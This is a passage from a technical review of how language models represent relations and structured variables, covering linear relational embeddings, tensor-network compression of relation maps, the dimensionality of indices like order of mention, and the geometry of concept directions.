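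Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied language models' activations at the full stop, which might summarise the sentence. Using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", they fitted a tensor product of words and grammatical roles to these activations. The fit explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in three language models. The tensor product represents each word jointly with its role, so "actor" is represented differently when the actor sees someone than when someone sees the actor. The representations of the three word-role pairs are then added together. The fit therefore supports additivity between the parts of a sentence, though it leaves up to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained.

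Dai and colleagues' attributes are the easier case, since each token has to record only its own cell. A compact additive code is plausible there. The interaction Zhou found does not contradict such a code, because that interaction comes from the final token of the prompt. One could test for an additive code by fitting the twelve class means at the attribute tokens in two ways, first as a sum of an entity part and a relation part, then with a free vector for each cell, and comparing how much variance each fit explains in new stories.

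## Relations as linear maps from subject to object

When a prompt asks for the capital of France, the model has to recall the answer from training instead of finding the right token in the text, as it does in those stories. By the middle layers, the activation at "France" holds much of what the model has learned about the country, and for some relations a single matrix maps that activation to the answer.

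### One matrix for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, describe this step with a *linear relational embedding*, a term from earlier work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton. Let *s* be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and *o* the last-layer activation from which the model produces the first token of the answer. For a given relation,

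*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* and the constant *b* are the same for every country, but capitals have one pair and currencies another.

Hernandez and colleagues take *W* from the model's derivative instead of fitting it by regression. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is", they compute how much each coordinate of *o* changes when each coordinate of *s* changes slightly. In GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, this gives a table of 16.8 million numbers. *W* is the average of these tables over eight countries. To get *b*, they multiply each country's table by its *s*, subtract the result from its *o*, and average the differences.

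They score a map by its *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. They test only facts the model gets right. The derivative understates how much the answer changes from one subject to another, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capitals. Multiplying *W* by 2.25 raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. Almost half of the 47 relations then scored above 0.6.

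| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits | Rank used for edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name to gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 17 |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 34 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 117 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 158 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 68 |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 243 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 173 |
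| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 217 |

GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but the linear map from company to chief executive almost never reproduces its answers. The maps do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

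### What the rank of an edit measures

If the map describes what the model does, inverting it should show how to change the answer. To change the answer from *o* to *o*′, Hernandez and colleagues add *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to the subject's activation and let the model continue. After one such edit, GPT-J completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

*W* scales different directions by different factors, and its inverse divides by those factors, so inverting *W* amplifies errors in the directions it shrinks. If *W* shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, an error of 0.1 in the target becomes an error of 10 in the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the directions with the largest factors, and the number they keep is the rank in the table. They searched for the rank that gave the most successful edits. Success first rises with rank, as the edit gains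 useful directions, then falls beyond about 256, as the added noise outweighs the benefit.

The chosen ranks run from 17 to 243, with a median of 114. These are the best-scoring ranks, not the minimum needed, and lower ranks may have worked almost as well. An occupation's gender has only two possible answers, so one direction is enough to turn either into the other, yet the best-scoring rank was 34. Five continents differ in at most four dimensions, but the best-scoring rank was 158.

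Even an exact minimum would measure something different from the dimension of an index. A relation index, like the one in the stories, records which relation is in question. *W* describes what happens once that is settled, and its rank is the number of independent directions in the subject's activation that affect the answer. Suppose four countries lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and so do their four capitals. A map that sends each country exactly to its capital has to preserve all three dimensions, so its rank is 3. A second map, from the same countries to four languages, may also have rank 3. Recording which of the two maps applies takes one dimension. With 24 countries in the same kind of arrangement, each exact map needs rank 23, but the choice between the two maps still takes one dimension. (A map that only has to put the right token first can have a lower rank.)

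### Compressing 47 maps together

Stored separately, the 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked how much of this is redundant. They treat the matrices as the pages of one three-dimensional table, an *order-3 tensor*, and replace it with a product of much smaller tables, a *tensor network*. In the simpler of their two designs, the map for a relation is

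*W* = *P*ₒ (*r*₁*M*₁ + *r*₂*M*₂ + … + *r*_q*M*_q) *P*ₛ

Here *P*ₛ reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to *m*, and *P*ₒ expands *m* coordinates back to 4,096. All relations share *P*ₛ, *P*ₒ and the *q* small matrices *M*. Each relation adds only its *q* weights *r*, which another shared matrix computes from a vector for that relation. The network has 4,096(2*m* + *q*) + *m*²*q* parameters. With *m* = 100 and *q* = 4, this is about 876,000, or 1/900 of the original number.

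Christ and colleagues trained such networks to produce the correct answers. The derivative method, applied to eight examples per relation, had a mean faithfulness of 0.41 on their data, and networks with fewer than a million parameters scored clearly higher. This comparison favours the networks because they were scored on the same facts they learned from. On held-out subjects, a network matched or beat the strategy of always guessing the most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger collection of 79 relations, its mean score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for that strategy.

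A fairer baseline is a separate low-rank map for each relation, trained in the same way. The networks beat that too, partly because separate maps need more parameters for the same rank. A rank-2 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 16,000 parameters, so 47 of them take 770,000, and at rank 3 they take more than a million. In a network with *m* = 100, all the maps share the large outer matrices, so each can have a rank of up to 100, but no higher. All the networks under a million parameters in Christ and colleagues' search had *m* of at most 100, so none of their maps needed the ranks above 100 that Hernandez and colleagues used for most of their edits.

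### Maps that extract a property

Relations could share parameters because some of them are nearly the same. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on relations they were not fitted to, so these maps are not specific to one relation. For example, a map fitted to landmarks and their countries also gives the country for other kinds of subject, such as languages. The same groups of interchangeable relations appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B.

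Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of" or "gender of", rather than encoding separate relations. The evidence for this is uneven. The maps for the gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits work on one another's subjects about 65 per cent of the time, but there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50 per cent. Relations whose answer is a country are a better test because they have many more possible answers. Some overlaps have nothing to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "greatest" and "great" begin with the same token. Relations that Christ and colleagues expected to share a property of age showed no overlap.

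Overlap in meaning can't fully explain the compression, because most of the original 47 maps work only on their own relation. The networks must also use something that unrelated relations have in common.

Each of these tests moved *W* and *b* together. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, separated them in OLMo 3 7B. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant *b* for one relation (capital or largest city) with the subject term *Ws* for the other. They did the same for the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct.

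| Constant for | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Subject term from "is known for" | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

When the constant for capitals is combined with the subject term for largest cities, the map still produces capitals. The constant therefore determines which relation the map computes, while the subject term supplies information about the country that both relations can use. A subject term from the neutral prompt "is known for" also works well for athletes, though less well for countries. These results cover only two pairs of closely related relations, and it would be surprising if the same division held for a country's capital and its currency.

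Grammatical relations depend more on *W* and less on the constant than other relations do. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, dropped the constant in GPT-J. Faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, fell only from 95 to 90 per cent, so *W* alone must distinguish a plural from a past tense. On other relations, faithfulness fell from 61 to 40 per cent.

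### How widely linearity holds

Rohweder and colleagues tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and found that faithfulness ranged from 7.5 per cent for a person's father to 87.5 per cent for a country's capital. Hernandez and colleagues had found a similarly wide range in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues could largely predict faithfulness from a score that doesn't use the relation. It measures how prominent the answer is in what the model is ready to output after a prompt like "France is known for". Across 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. This suggests that a relation looks linear when the subject's activation already makes its answer prominent. The prediction fails at the extremes. The map succeeds for the gender of a name, even though that answer isn't prominent, because there are only two options.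 With hundreds of possible fathers, it fails whatever the score.

Faithfulness can also overstate how well a map works, because it is measured only on the first token of the answer. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo's answer about where they studied began with "University", so matching that token is little evidence that the map identifies the particular university.

The derivative method can also miss relations that are linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to match the model's own answer probabilities for a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for language scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement with the model, while the derivative method worked only for truth. A poor linear relational embedding is therefore weak evidence that a relation is nonlinear. Linearity also depends on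 the model, as the probe for language scored 0.62 in Gemma 2 2B.

Probes trained on more data find linear structure in a wide range of facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map for each relation from the subject's activation to the output vector of the answer's first token. They used five models and facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. On a separate benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary in 53 to 55 per cent of cases in three models, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. They chose the rank of each map, 512, in advance, so 512 dimensions are enough for these scores, but the minimum could be far lower.

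A linear map returns an answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. For example, one model said that the invented star "Bolo-03459" is in Scorpius. Some of the correlation may arise because guessing is easier when there are few plausible answers, which the paper's controls only partly rule out.

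### Identifying a relation and storing its answers

The activation at "France" can't depend on a question that comes later in the text. If the model reads the answer from that activation, the activation must already encode France's capital, currency and language. The question then only has to select one of them. We should therefore expect the relation to need few dimensions and the answers to need many.

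In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing in Llama 2 7B. With raw activations, sums like this gave the right city 47 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent when they first applied a transformation built from 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, and it held up when they cut the transformation's rank from 4,096 to 256. So the step from a country to its capital is roughly one fixed vector, while the countries and cities occupy a space of up to 256 dimensions.

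Christ and colleagues built a similar division into their networks. One network had ten coordinates for the relation and 300 each for the subject and the answer. These sizes were fixed in advance too. They trained the network on some of 50 arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", and then gave it vectors for relations it had never seen. The maps it produced were right 96 per cent of the time. But arithmetic is an easy case, because a single number distinguishes "plus 6" from "plus 7". With ordinary relations, the network succeeded only when its training data included a nearly interchangeable relation.

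No experiment has measured the minimum number of dimensions needed to identify a relation in ordinary text. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used probes on the outputs of attention heads just before the answer to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, with about 91 per cent accuracy. The class means for five relations differ in at most four dimensions, but the probes used 3,000 features per relation.

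The number of dimensions needed to store the answers depends mainly on how many relations each subject has. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a small transformer can store *R* relations for *N* subjects in activation vectors whose dimension grows in proportion to *R* log *N*. Doubling the number of relations therefore doubles the dimension, while doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount per relation. In their experiments with random facts, 128 coordinates were enough for 16 relations among 4,096 subjects, or eight coordinates per relation. Each subject's vector was roughly a sum of its 16 answers, and the feed-forward network selected the one for the requested relation. With only 24 to 48 coordinates, the answers interfered with one another, and about 80 per cent of the errors were the correct subject's answer for a different relation, as if a model had given France's currency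 when asked for its capital.

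## Why a few dimensions may be enough, and what they cost

An activation with 4,096 coordinates has enough dimensions to give each of seven boxes, or each of 150 character counts, its own direction. Models often use fewer than one dimension per value, and researchers have proposed several reasons. Some apply to a single variable, while others only explain why several variables together take fewer dimensions than they would if each combination of values had its own.

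### Generalisation and limited space

Heinzerling and Inui expected to find a low-dimensional representation of years. They assumed that a model generalises if and only if its representations reflect the structure of the data. Language models do reasonably well on questions about dates and places, so they must generalise to some extent. Years form a number line, so the activations should contain something close to a line.

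The premise doesn't determine the number of dimensions, because a curve that winds through six dimensions also reflects the order of the years. It is also stronger than necessary for values the model has already encountered, since a linear readout can assign the right numbers to the four corners of a tetrahedron, which have no order. Order helps only with a new value that belongs between two old ones.

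Recalling that Karl Popper was born in 1902 takes memory more than generalisation, and networks can memorise equally well with different geometries. Ravfogel and colleagues compared small networks that could adjust their subject vectors with networks that had fixed ones, at the same accuracy of about 57 per cent. The right subject's answer for the wrong relation accounted for 84 per cent of the errors with adjustable vectors, but only 39 per cent with fixed vectors.

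Limited space may be another reason models use few dimensions per variable, since one activation holds many variables at once. If every variable had a subspace at right angles to all the others, 4,096 coordinates could hold 2,048 two-dimensional variables, but only 40 with a hundred dimensions each. Models can exceed these limits through *superposition*, in which the subspaces overlap slightly. This causes little interference because most variables are absent from any given text. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes superposition as the generally agreed explanation of how a model can have many more features than dimensions.

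But superposition also weakens the argument that using fewer dimensions saves space. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a vector of length 1 in a random direction has an average squared projection of 1/4,096 onto any other direction, whether it belongs to a variable with two dimensions or a hundred. Interference therefore depends mainly on how many variables are present and how long their vectors are, and much less on how many dimensions each variable uses.

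Crowding can also be fairly harmless. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to find an item by matching two hidden variables. Heads with only eight coordinates reached 99 per cent accuracy when the variables were discrete, even when the two had up to twelve dimensions in total. With continuous variables, accuracy fell to about 85 per cent.

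### Factoring

The savings are much larger when a model represents several variables separately instead of jointly. In the experiment by Shai and colleagues, separate beliefs about five processes with three states each took about 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, instead of the 3⁵ − 1 = 242 that a joint belief needs. (Each belief loses one dimension because its probabilities must sum to 1.)

If the processes are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so the 10 dimensions contain all the information in the 242. This remains true if the processes influence one another, as long as they are independent once the model has seen the token.

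The token vectors showed the same saving. Each of the 432 tokens stood for a different combination of five hidden symbols, three with three options and two with four (3³ × 4² = 432). The training data did not label these symbols, but the learned vectors varied in only about 12 dimensions. That is the number needed to encode the five symbols separately, with two dimensions for each three-option symbol and three for each four-option symbol (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12).

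Shai and colleagues also tested what happens when separate codes lose information. They replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which ones they had replaced. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, so beliefs about the processes become linked, and the 10 dimensions can no longer express them fully. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and expanded further when there was more noise. The small transformers therefore learned the compact code first, even when it made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large models trained on ordinary text do the same, but this is an extrapolation.

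Factoring explains why the dimensions of several variables add instead of multiplying. It doesn't explain why a single variable would take fewer than *K* − 1 dimensions, because each process here has three states and uses the maximum of two dimensions. For three people and four relations, factoring reduces the maximum from eleven dimensions to five. Something else must explain a reduction from five to two, with one line for each index.

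### Word statistics

For words such as the names of months, the reason may lie in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words *i* and *j*, the relevant quantity is approximately

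log( *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) )

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. These quantities form a large table. An earlier result, which Karkada and colleagues build on, is that the components of the word vectors are the strongest patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors).

How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. When a table of co-occurrences has this symmetry, its patterns are always waves that go round the year once, twice, three times and so on. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine wave. The slowest pair places the months on a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same argument gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found shapes close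 to these predictions in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models.

The theory explains the circle, but it doesn't predict that the months take only two dimensions. Suppose the quantity in the table falls by a constant factor *r* with each month of separation, which is roughly what Karkada and colleagues observe. For twelve months, the variance along each wave that goes round the year *n* times is then proportional to

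1 / (1 + *r*² − 2*r* cos(2π*n*/12))

The slowest pair holds its largest share of the variance when *r* is close to 1. Even then, the share is only 63 per cent, and the participation ratio is 4.6 out of a possible 11. The other nine dimensions are weak, but together they hold the remaining 37 per cent.

These weaker waves are useful for reading off a value. Karkada and colleagues prove that when a linear probe uses the *k* strongest components, the share of the variation it leaves unexplained falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k* for a variable like time, and to 1/√*k* for a position on a map. This is another reason predicting a year may take several components.

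The circle is also robust. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on months occurring with other months, the months (apart from May) still formed a circle in the right order in vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

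Modell and colleagues derive curves differently, by assuming that nearby values have similar activations and that different values have different ones. A cyclic variable then has to form a loop, and a variable with a beginning and an end has to form an open curve. If similarity also depends only on the distance between values, equal steps in the variable cover equal lengths along the curve. These assumptions don't limit how many dimensions the curve can span.

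They also suggest why bending might help a model. On a shallow arc, a linear readout can recover the value *z* but not much else. If the curve also has coordinates for *z*², *z*³, up to *z*^*p*, it occupies up to *p* + 2 dimensions, and a linear readout can compute any polynomial in *z* of degree *p*. Each layer begins with linear operations, so extra dimensions let it compute more functions of *z* in a single step.

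Karkada and colleagues' proofs apply only to word embeddings, although their predictions also hold for language models. Order of mention is harder to explain this way, because a box with any letter can come second in a list.

### Comparing vectors in attention heads

How a model uses an index may matter more. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the key with the largest inner product. Suppose the keys for the boxes lie on a line, so that the key for box *i* is *c* + *i*·*u*. Its product with a query *q* is

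*q*·*c* + *i*(*q*·*u*)

With one dimension, a head's attention score for box *i* either rises or falls steadily with *i*. The head can therefore pick out the first or last box, but no query makes it attend most to a box in the middle. To select any one of three or more values, a head needs a second dimension.

The second dimension can be quite small. The five points on the shallow bend described earlier have coordinates (*t*, *t*²/4), and the query (2*s*, −4) gives each point the score

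2*st* − *t*² = *s*² − (*t* − *s*)²

This is greatest at *t* = *s*, so the head can select every point, although the second component holds only 8 per cent of the variance. A PCA plot in which the boxes seem to lie on a line may thus hide exactly the component that makes the middle boxes selectable. (A feed-forward network can pick out a middle value on a line, so the restriction applies to attention alone.)

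One dimension is enough for two values, because both are at the ends. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found such a case in GPT-2 Small, an early model whose heads reduce 768 coordinates to 64. In the texts about Mary and John, a *mover head* copies one of the names to the output, and *inhibition heads* in earlier layers make it less likely to copy the name that occurs twice. Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's output into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. They calculated from the weights how strongly the mover head responds to each part. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average.

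Deleting the strongest part of one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent. Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's output with multiples of its strongest direction. Depending on the sign of the multiple, the mover head avoided either whichever name came first or whichever came second. The signal therefore encodes the order in which the names appear, regardless of what the names are. The head that detects repeated names communicates with the inhibition heads along two directions. However, Merullo and colleagues found no comparable low-dimensional channel for signals that affect a later head's keys.

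Lee and colleagues studied newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with lists of nine objects in nine boxes. For each head, they multiplied every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of a box's key. They averaged the resulting tables separately for boxes whose order matched that of the object in the question and for the other boxes. Subtracting the second average from the first removes whatever does not depend on order. Two or three directions usually accounted for 99 per cent of the squared size of the difference. In a similar comparison for the object's identity, it took nine or ten.

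Nine positions could take up to eight dimensions, and the measured number did not appear to grow when the lists had more objects. This is some of the best evidence that order of mention is compact at the point where the model uses it, and it fits the minimum of two dimensions for selecting middle boxes. However, the measure gives little weight to weak directions. A direction with a tenth of the main direction's variance among both queries and keys contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared size. Lee and colleagues also swapped the order coordinates of two boxes' keys, which moved part of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping order and identity together moved most of the attention, and swaps in random subspaces had almost no effect.

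Their result for categories is less informative. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a single direction, but each comparison used queries about one category and two groups of keys, so we would expect about one direction however the model arranges the categories. Five unrelated categories would also give five directions.

### The cost of a circle

Two dimensions are enough to select any value, but the values get harder to tell apart as their number grows. Suppose *K* keys of length 1 are evenly spaced on a circle, and the query points exactly at the right one. Its product with that key is 1, and its product with each neighbouring key is cos(2π/*K*). The head's margin is therefore

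1 − cos(2π/*K*)

This is 0.38 for the days of the week and 0.13 for the months. In a simplex, every pair of different keys has the product −1/(*K* − 1), so the margin is

1 + 1/(*K* − 1)

It never falls below 1, but the simplex takes *K* − 1 dimensions.

A head can compensate for a small margin by using longer vectors, which multiply all the products by the same factor before the head turns them into attention weights. The table shows the factor the head needs to give the right value 90 per cent of the attention. The last column shows how often the right value still has the largest product if the query has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction.

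| Arrangement | Dimensions | Margin | Factor for 90% of attention | Right value selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 4 values | 2 | 1.00 | 2.9 | over 99.9% |
| Circle, 8 values | 2 | 0.29 | 9.9 | 94% |
| Circle, 20 values | 2 | 0.05 | 59 | 57% |
| Simplex, 4 values | 3 | 1.33 | 2.5 | over 99.9% |
| Simplex, 8 values | 7 | 1.14 | 3.6 | over 99.9% |
| Simplex, 20 values | 19 | 1.05 | 4.9 | over 99% |

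The last column follows from the same reasoning as a result that Zhou proves for fact addresses. Suppose the activation is at the intended address apart from a random error with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the model uses the nearest address. If the closest other address is at distance *d* and there are *n* facts, the probability of selecting the right fact is between

1 − (*n* − 1)·*Q*(*d*/2σ) and 1 − *Q*(*d*/2σ)

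where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. For keys of equal length, the nearest key is also the one with the largest product, and *d*² is twice the margin. On a circle, only the two neighbours matter, so the probability is almost exactly 1 − 2*Q*(*d*/2σ).

Zhou compared this with measurements for 54 addresses, from lists of four, six and eight facts in three models. Within each model, the distance to the nearest address explained 82 per cent of the variation in how often ordinal vectors reached a fact. This agrees well with the bound. But the gaps between addresses shrink along the list, so isolated addresses tend to come early, and early facts may also be easier to reach for other reasons.

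Merullo and colleagues found similar crowding in GPT-2, which uses a three-dimensional subspace to index the items in a list. The model had trouble copying the right item when many items shared this subspace, and adjusting the activations or weights often raised accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The networks of Ravfogel and colleagues that had too few coordinates also sometimes gave the answer for a subject with a similar vector, or an answer close to the right one. Together with answers for the wrong relation, these made up 84 to 89 per cent of all errors.

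A few more dimensions make values much easier to distinguish. Bafna and colleagues prove that 7,000 vectors of length 1 can fit in 29 dimensions with no two having a cosine above 9/11, which leaves a margin of at least 0.18. On a circle, the margin for 7,000 values would be 0.0000004. Their proof picks the vectors at random and shows that this has at least an 18 per cent chance of working, but random vectors have no useful order. The six-dimensional curve for character counts seems to be a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar while making distant ones easier to distinguish than on a circle.

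### Variables that take many dimensions

These arguments don't imply that every structured variable will be compact, and some measured dimensions are much higher. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. The model answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, but only 40 per cent after the researchers changed the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent relation.

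Tang and colleagues then looked for the directions at layer 30 that vary with the targets, across 34 relations. They needed 68 to 73 directions to account for 98 per cent of the covariance. Copying a 73-dimensional subspace from the intact prompt into the disrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5 per cent, which is 78.8 per cent of the possible gain. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy at 40 per cent. In a separate test with two relations, swapping the subspace made the model follow the other relation in 58.8 per cent of cases. The rate was 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for one from unrelated relations.

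The subspace has about 70 dimensions, which is few compared with the full 4,096 but about twice as many as the relations alone can explain, because 34 class means differ in at most 33 dimensions. The subspace must therefore contain something besides the identity of the relation. The extra dimensions may well hold the answer itself, since layer 30 is close to the output and the intact prompt contains the same question. Copying the answer would also restore accuracy, so about 70 is best read as an upper estimate for this method and layer, not as the number of dimensions needed to specify a relation.

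Language identity took up even more dimensions. Bafna and colleagues trained small encoders on up to 100 languages and compared the vectors of sentences with the vectors of their translations. The effective dimension of the differences rose with the number of languages, up to half the number of dimensions in the vectors. The subspaces for language and meaning also overlapped considerably, even in training conditions where adding languages did no harm. This is very different from the 30 extra dimensions that would be enough for 7,000 languages.

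Much of the gap could come from the measurement. Bafna and colleagues compute the participation ratio from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives weak directions far more weight. If ten directions had a variance of 1 and another 500 had a variance of 0.01, the usual ratio would be 22, but theirs would be 240. They also include each sentence's difference separately, so any changes of emphasis or meaning in the translation are included too. The test texts cover at most 90 languages, so the class means for languages can differ in no more than 89 dimensions.

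*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), in contrast, finds that linear probes can separate languages starting in very early layers, and takes this as support for low-dimensional language subspaces. But probes can separate languages just as easily if each language has an unrelated direction. A better test of both results would be to average the activations for each language over many sentences, then count the dimensions these averages span as more languages are added.

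## What a small dimension implies for the idea of a concept direction

Researchers often speak of a model's direction for a concept, such as "French", "refusal" or "true". If a model represents seven boxes in a plane, the boxes can't all have linearly independent directions. Whether "third box" still has its own direction depends on what "direction" means, and researchers use the term in at least three different senses.

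### Steps, reading vectors and axes

A *step* is the difference between two class means, such as the vector that changes "first" to "second" when we add it to an activation. A *reading vector* is the weight vector of a linear probe, which we use to score each activation. An *axis* is a direction along which an ordered variable increases, as order of mention does along the first component in Llama 2.

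When points are evenly spaced on a line, the steps between neighbours are all equal and point along the axis. When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, each step points in a different direction, so there is no such axis. Each day still has a reading vector on which it scores highest, pointing from the centre of the circle to that day. If seven boxes have unrelated directions, every possible numbering of the boxes has an axis that puts them in that order, so none of these axes means much.

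Published work often moves between these senses of "direction". *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) defines the direction for a two-sided concept, such as valid or invalid, as a step. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists both steps and probe weights as evidence for the same hypothesis. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusals that edits activations in two ways, both of which work. The first adds a vector, so the result depends on the vector's length. The second removes everything along that vector, so the result depends only on the line it lies on. Yao and colleagues also prove that converting a reading vector into a step requires choosing how to measure angles.

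### Representing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies how far the vector that represents a feature can be from the vector that reads it. Suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (10, 1). The reading vector for cats, (1, −10), has a dot product of 1 with the cat vector and 10 − 10 = 0 with the happiness vector. The reading vector for happiness, (0, 1), has dot products of 0 and 1. Both features can be read exactly, but each reading vector is 84 degrees away from the vector that represents the same feature.

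The vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it must have a dot product of 1, so the cosine between them is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Garg and colleagues prove that many features can share a space even when all the representing vectors are nearly parallel to each other, and so are all the reading vectors. Each reading vector only has to be nearly at right angles to the vectors that represent the other features. This arrangement is sensitive to noise, since a reading vector of length 10 multiplies random errors by ten. They also prove that if every vector has a length close to 1, a feature's two vectors nearly coincide.

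Something similar happens in real models. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) collected activations for true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", then computed the step from false to true and fitted a reading vector by logistic regression. The two classified statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy. But adding the step to LLaMA 2 13B's activations for false statements moved the model's verdict 77 per cent of the way to its verdict for true statements, compared with 13 per cent for the reading vector. In the 70B model, the figures were 58 and 55 per cent. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its vector away from unrelated features that overlap with truth, much as the probe did in the earlier five-coordinate example.

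### Four values at the corners of a square

The main argument against a separate direction for every value is based on the requirement that a distinct concept should have a direction along which we can change it without changing the others. If *K* values lie in fewer than *K* − 1 dimensions, the differences between them are linearly dependent, so at least some of the values cannot be changed without changing others.

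*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally requires that an edit to one attribute leave others unchanged, but only those that are *causally separable* from it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with gender and language. "Second" and "third" exclude each other, so the requirement doesn't apply to them. Raising the probability of one value must also lower the total probability of the others. For the values of a single variable, a fairer requirement is that the edit leave the odds among the other values unchanged.

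The smallest interesting case has four values at the corners of a square.

| Value | Position | After removing the first coordinate | Best linear score for "is it 3?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.25 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.75 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.25 |

The steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 3 are both (2, 0). Removing that direction makes 1 identical to 2 and 3 identical to 4, so we can't erase one distinction and keep the other.

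Scores run into the same problem. The positions of 1 and 3 have the same sum as the positions of 2 and 4, so any linear score satisfies

score(1) + score(3) = score(2) + score(4)

A score that is 0 for values 1, 2 and 4 must therefore be 0 for 3 too. The best linear score, in the last column, has an R² of 2/3.

The requirement about odds also fails. Suppose the model scores each value by taking the dot product of the activation with that value's position. Then the scores of 1 and 3 have the same total as those of 2 and 4 for every activation. An edit that keeps the odds among 1, 2 and 4 fixed must change all three scores by the same amount. Because the two totals stay equal, the score of 3 changes by that amount too, so its odds also stay the same.

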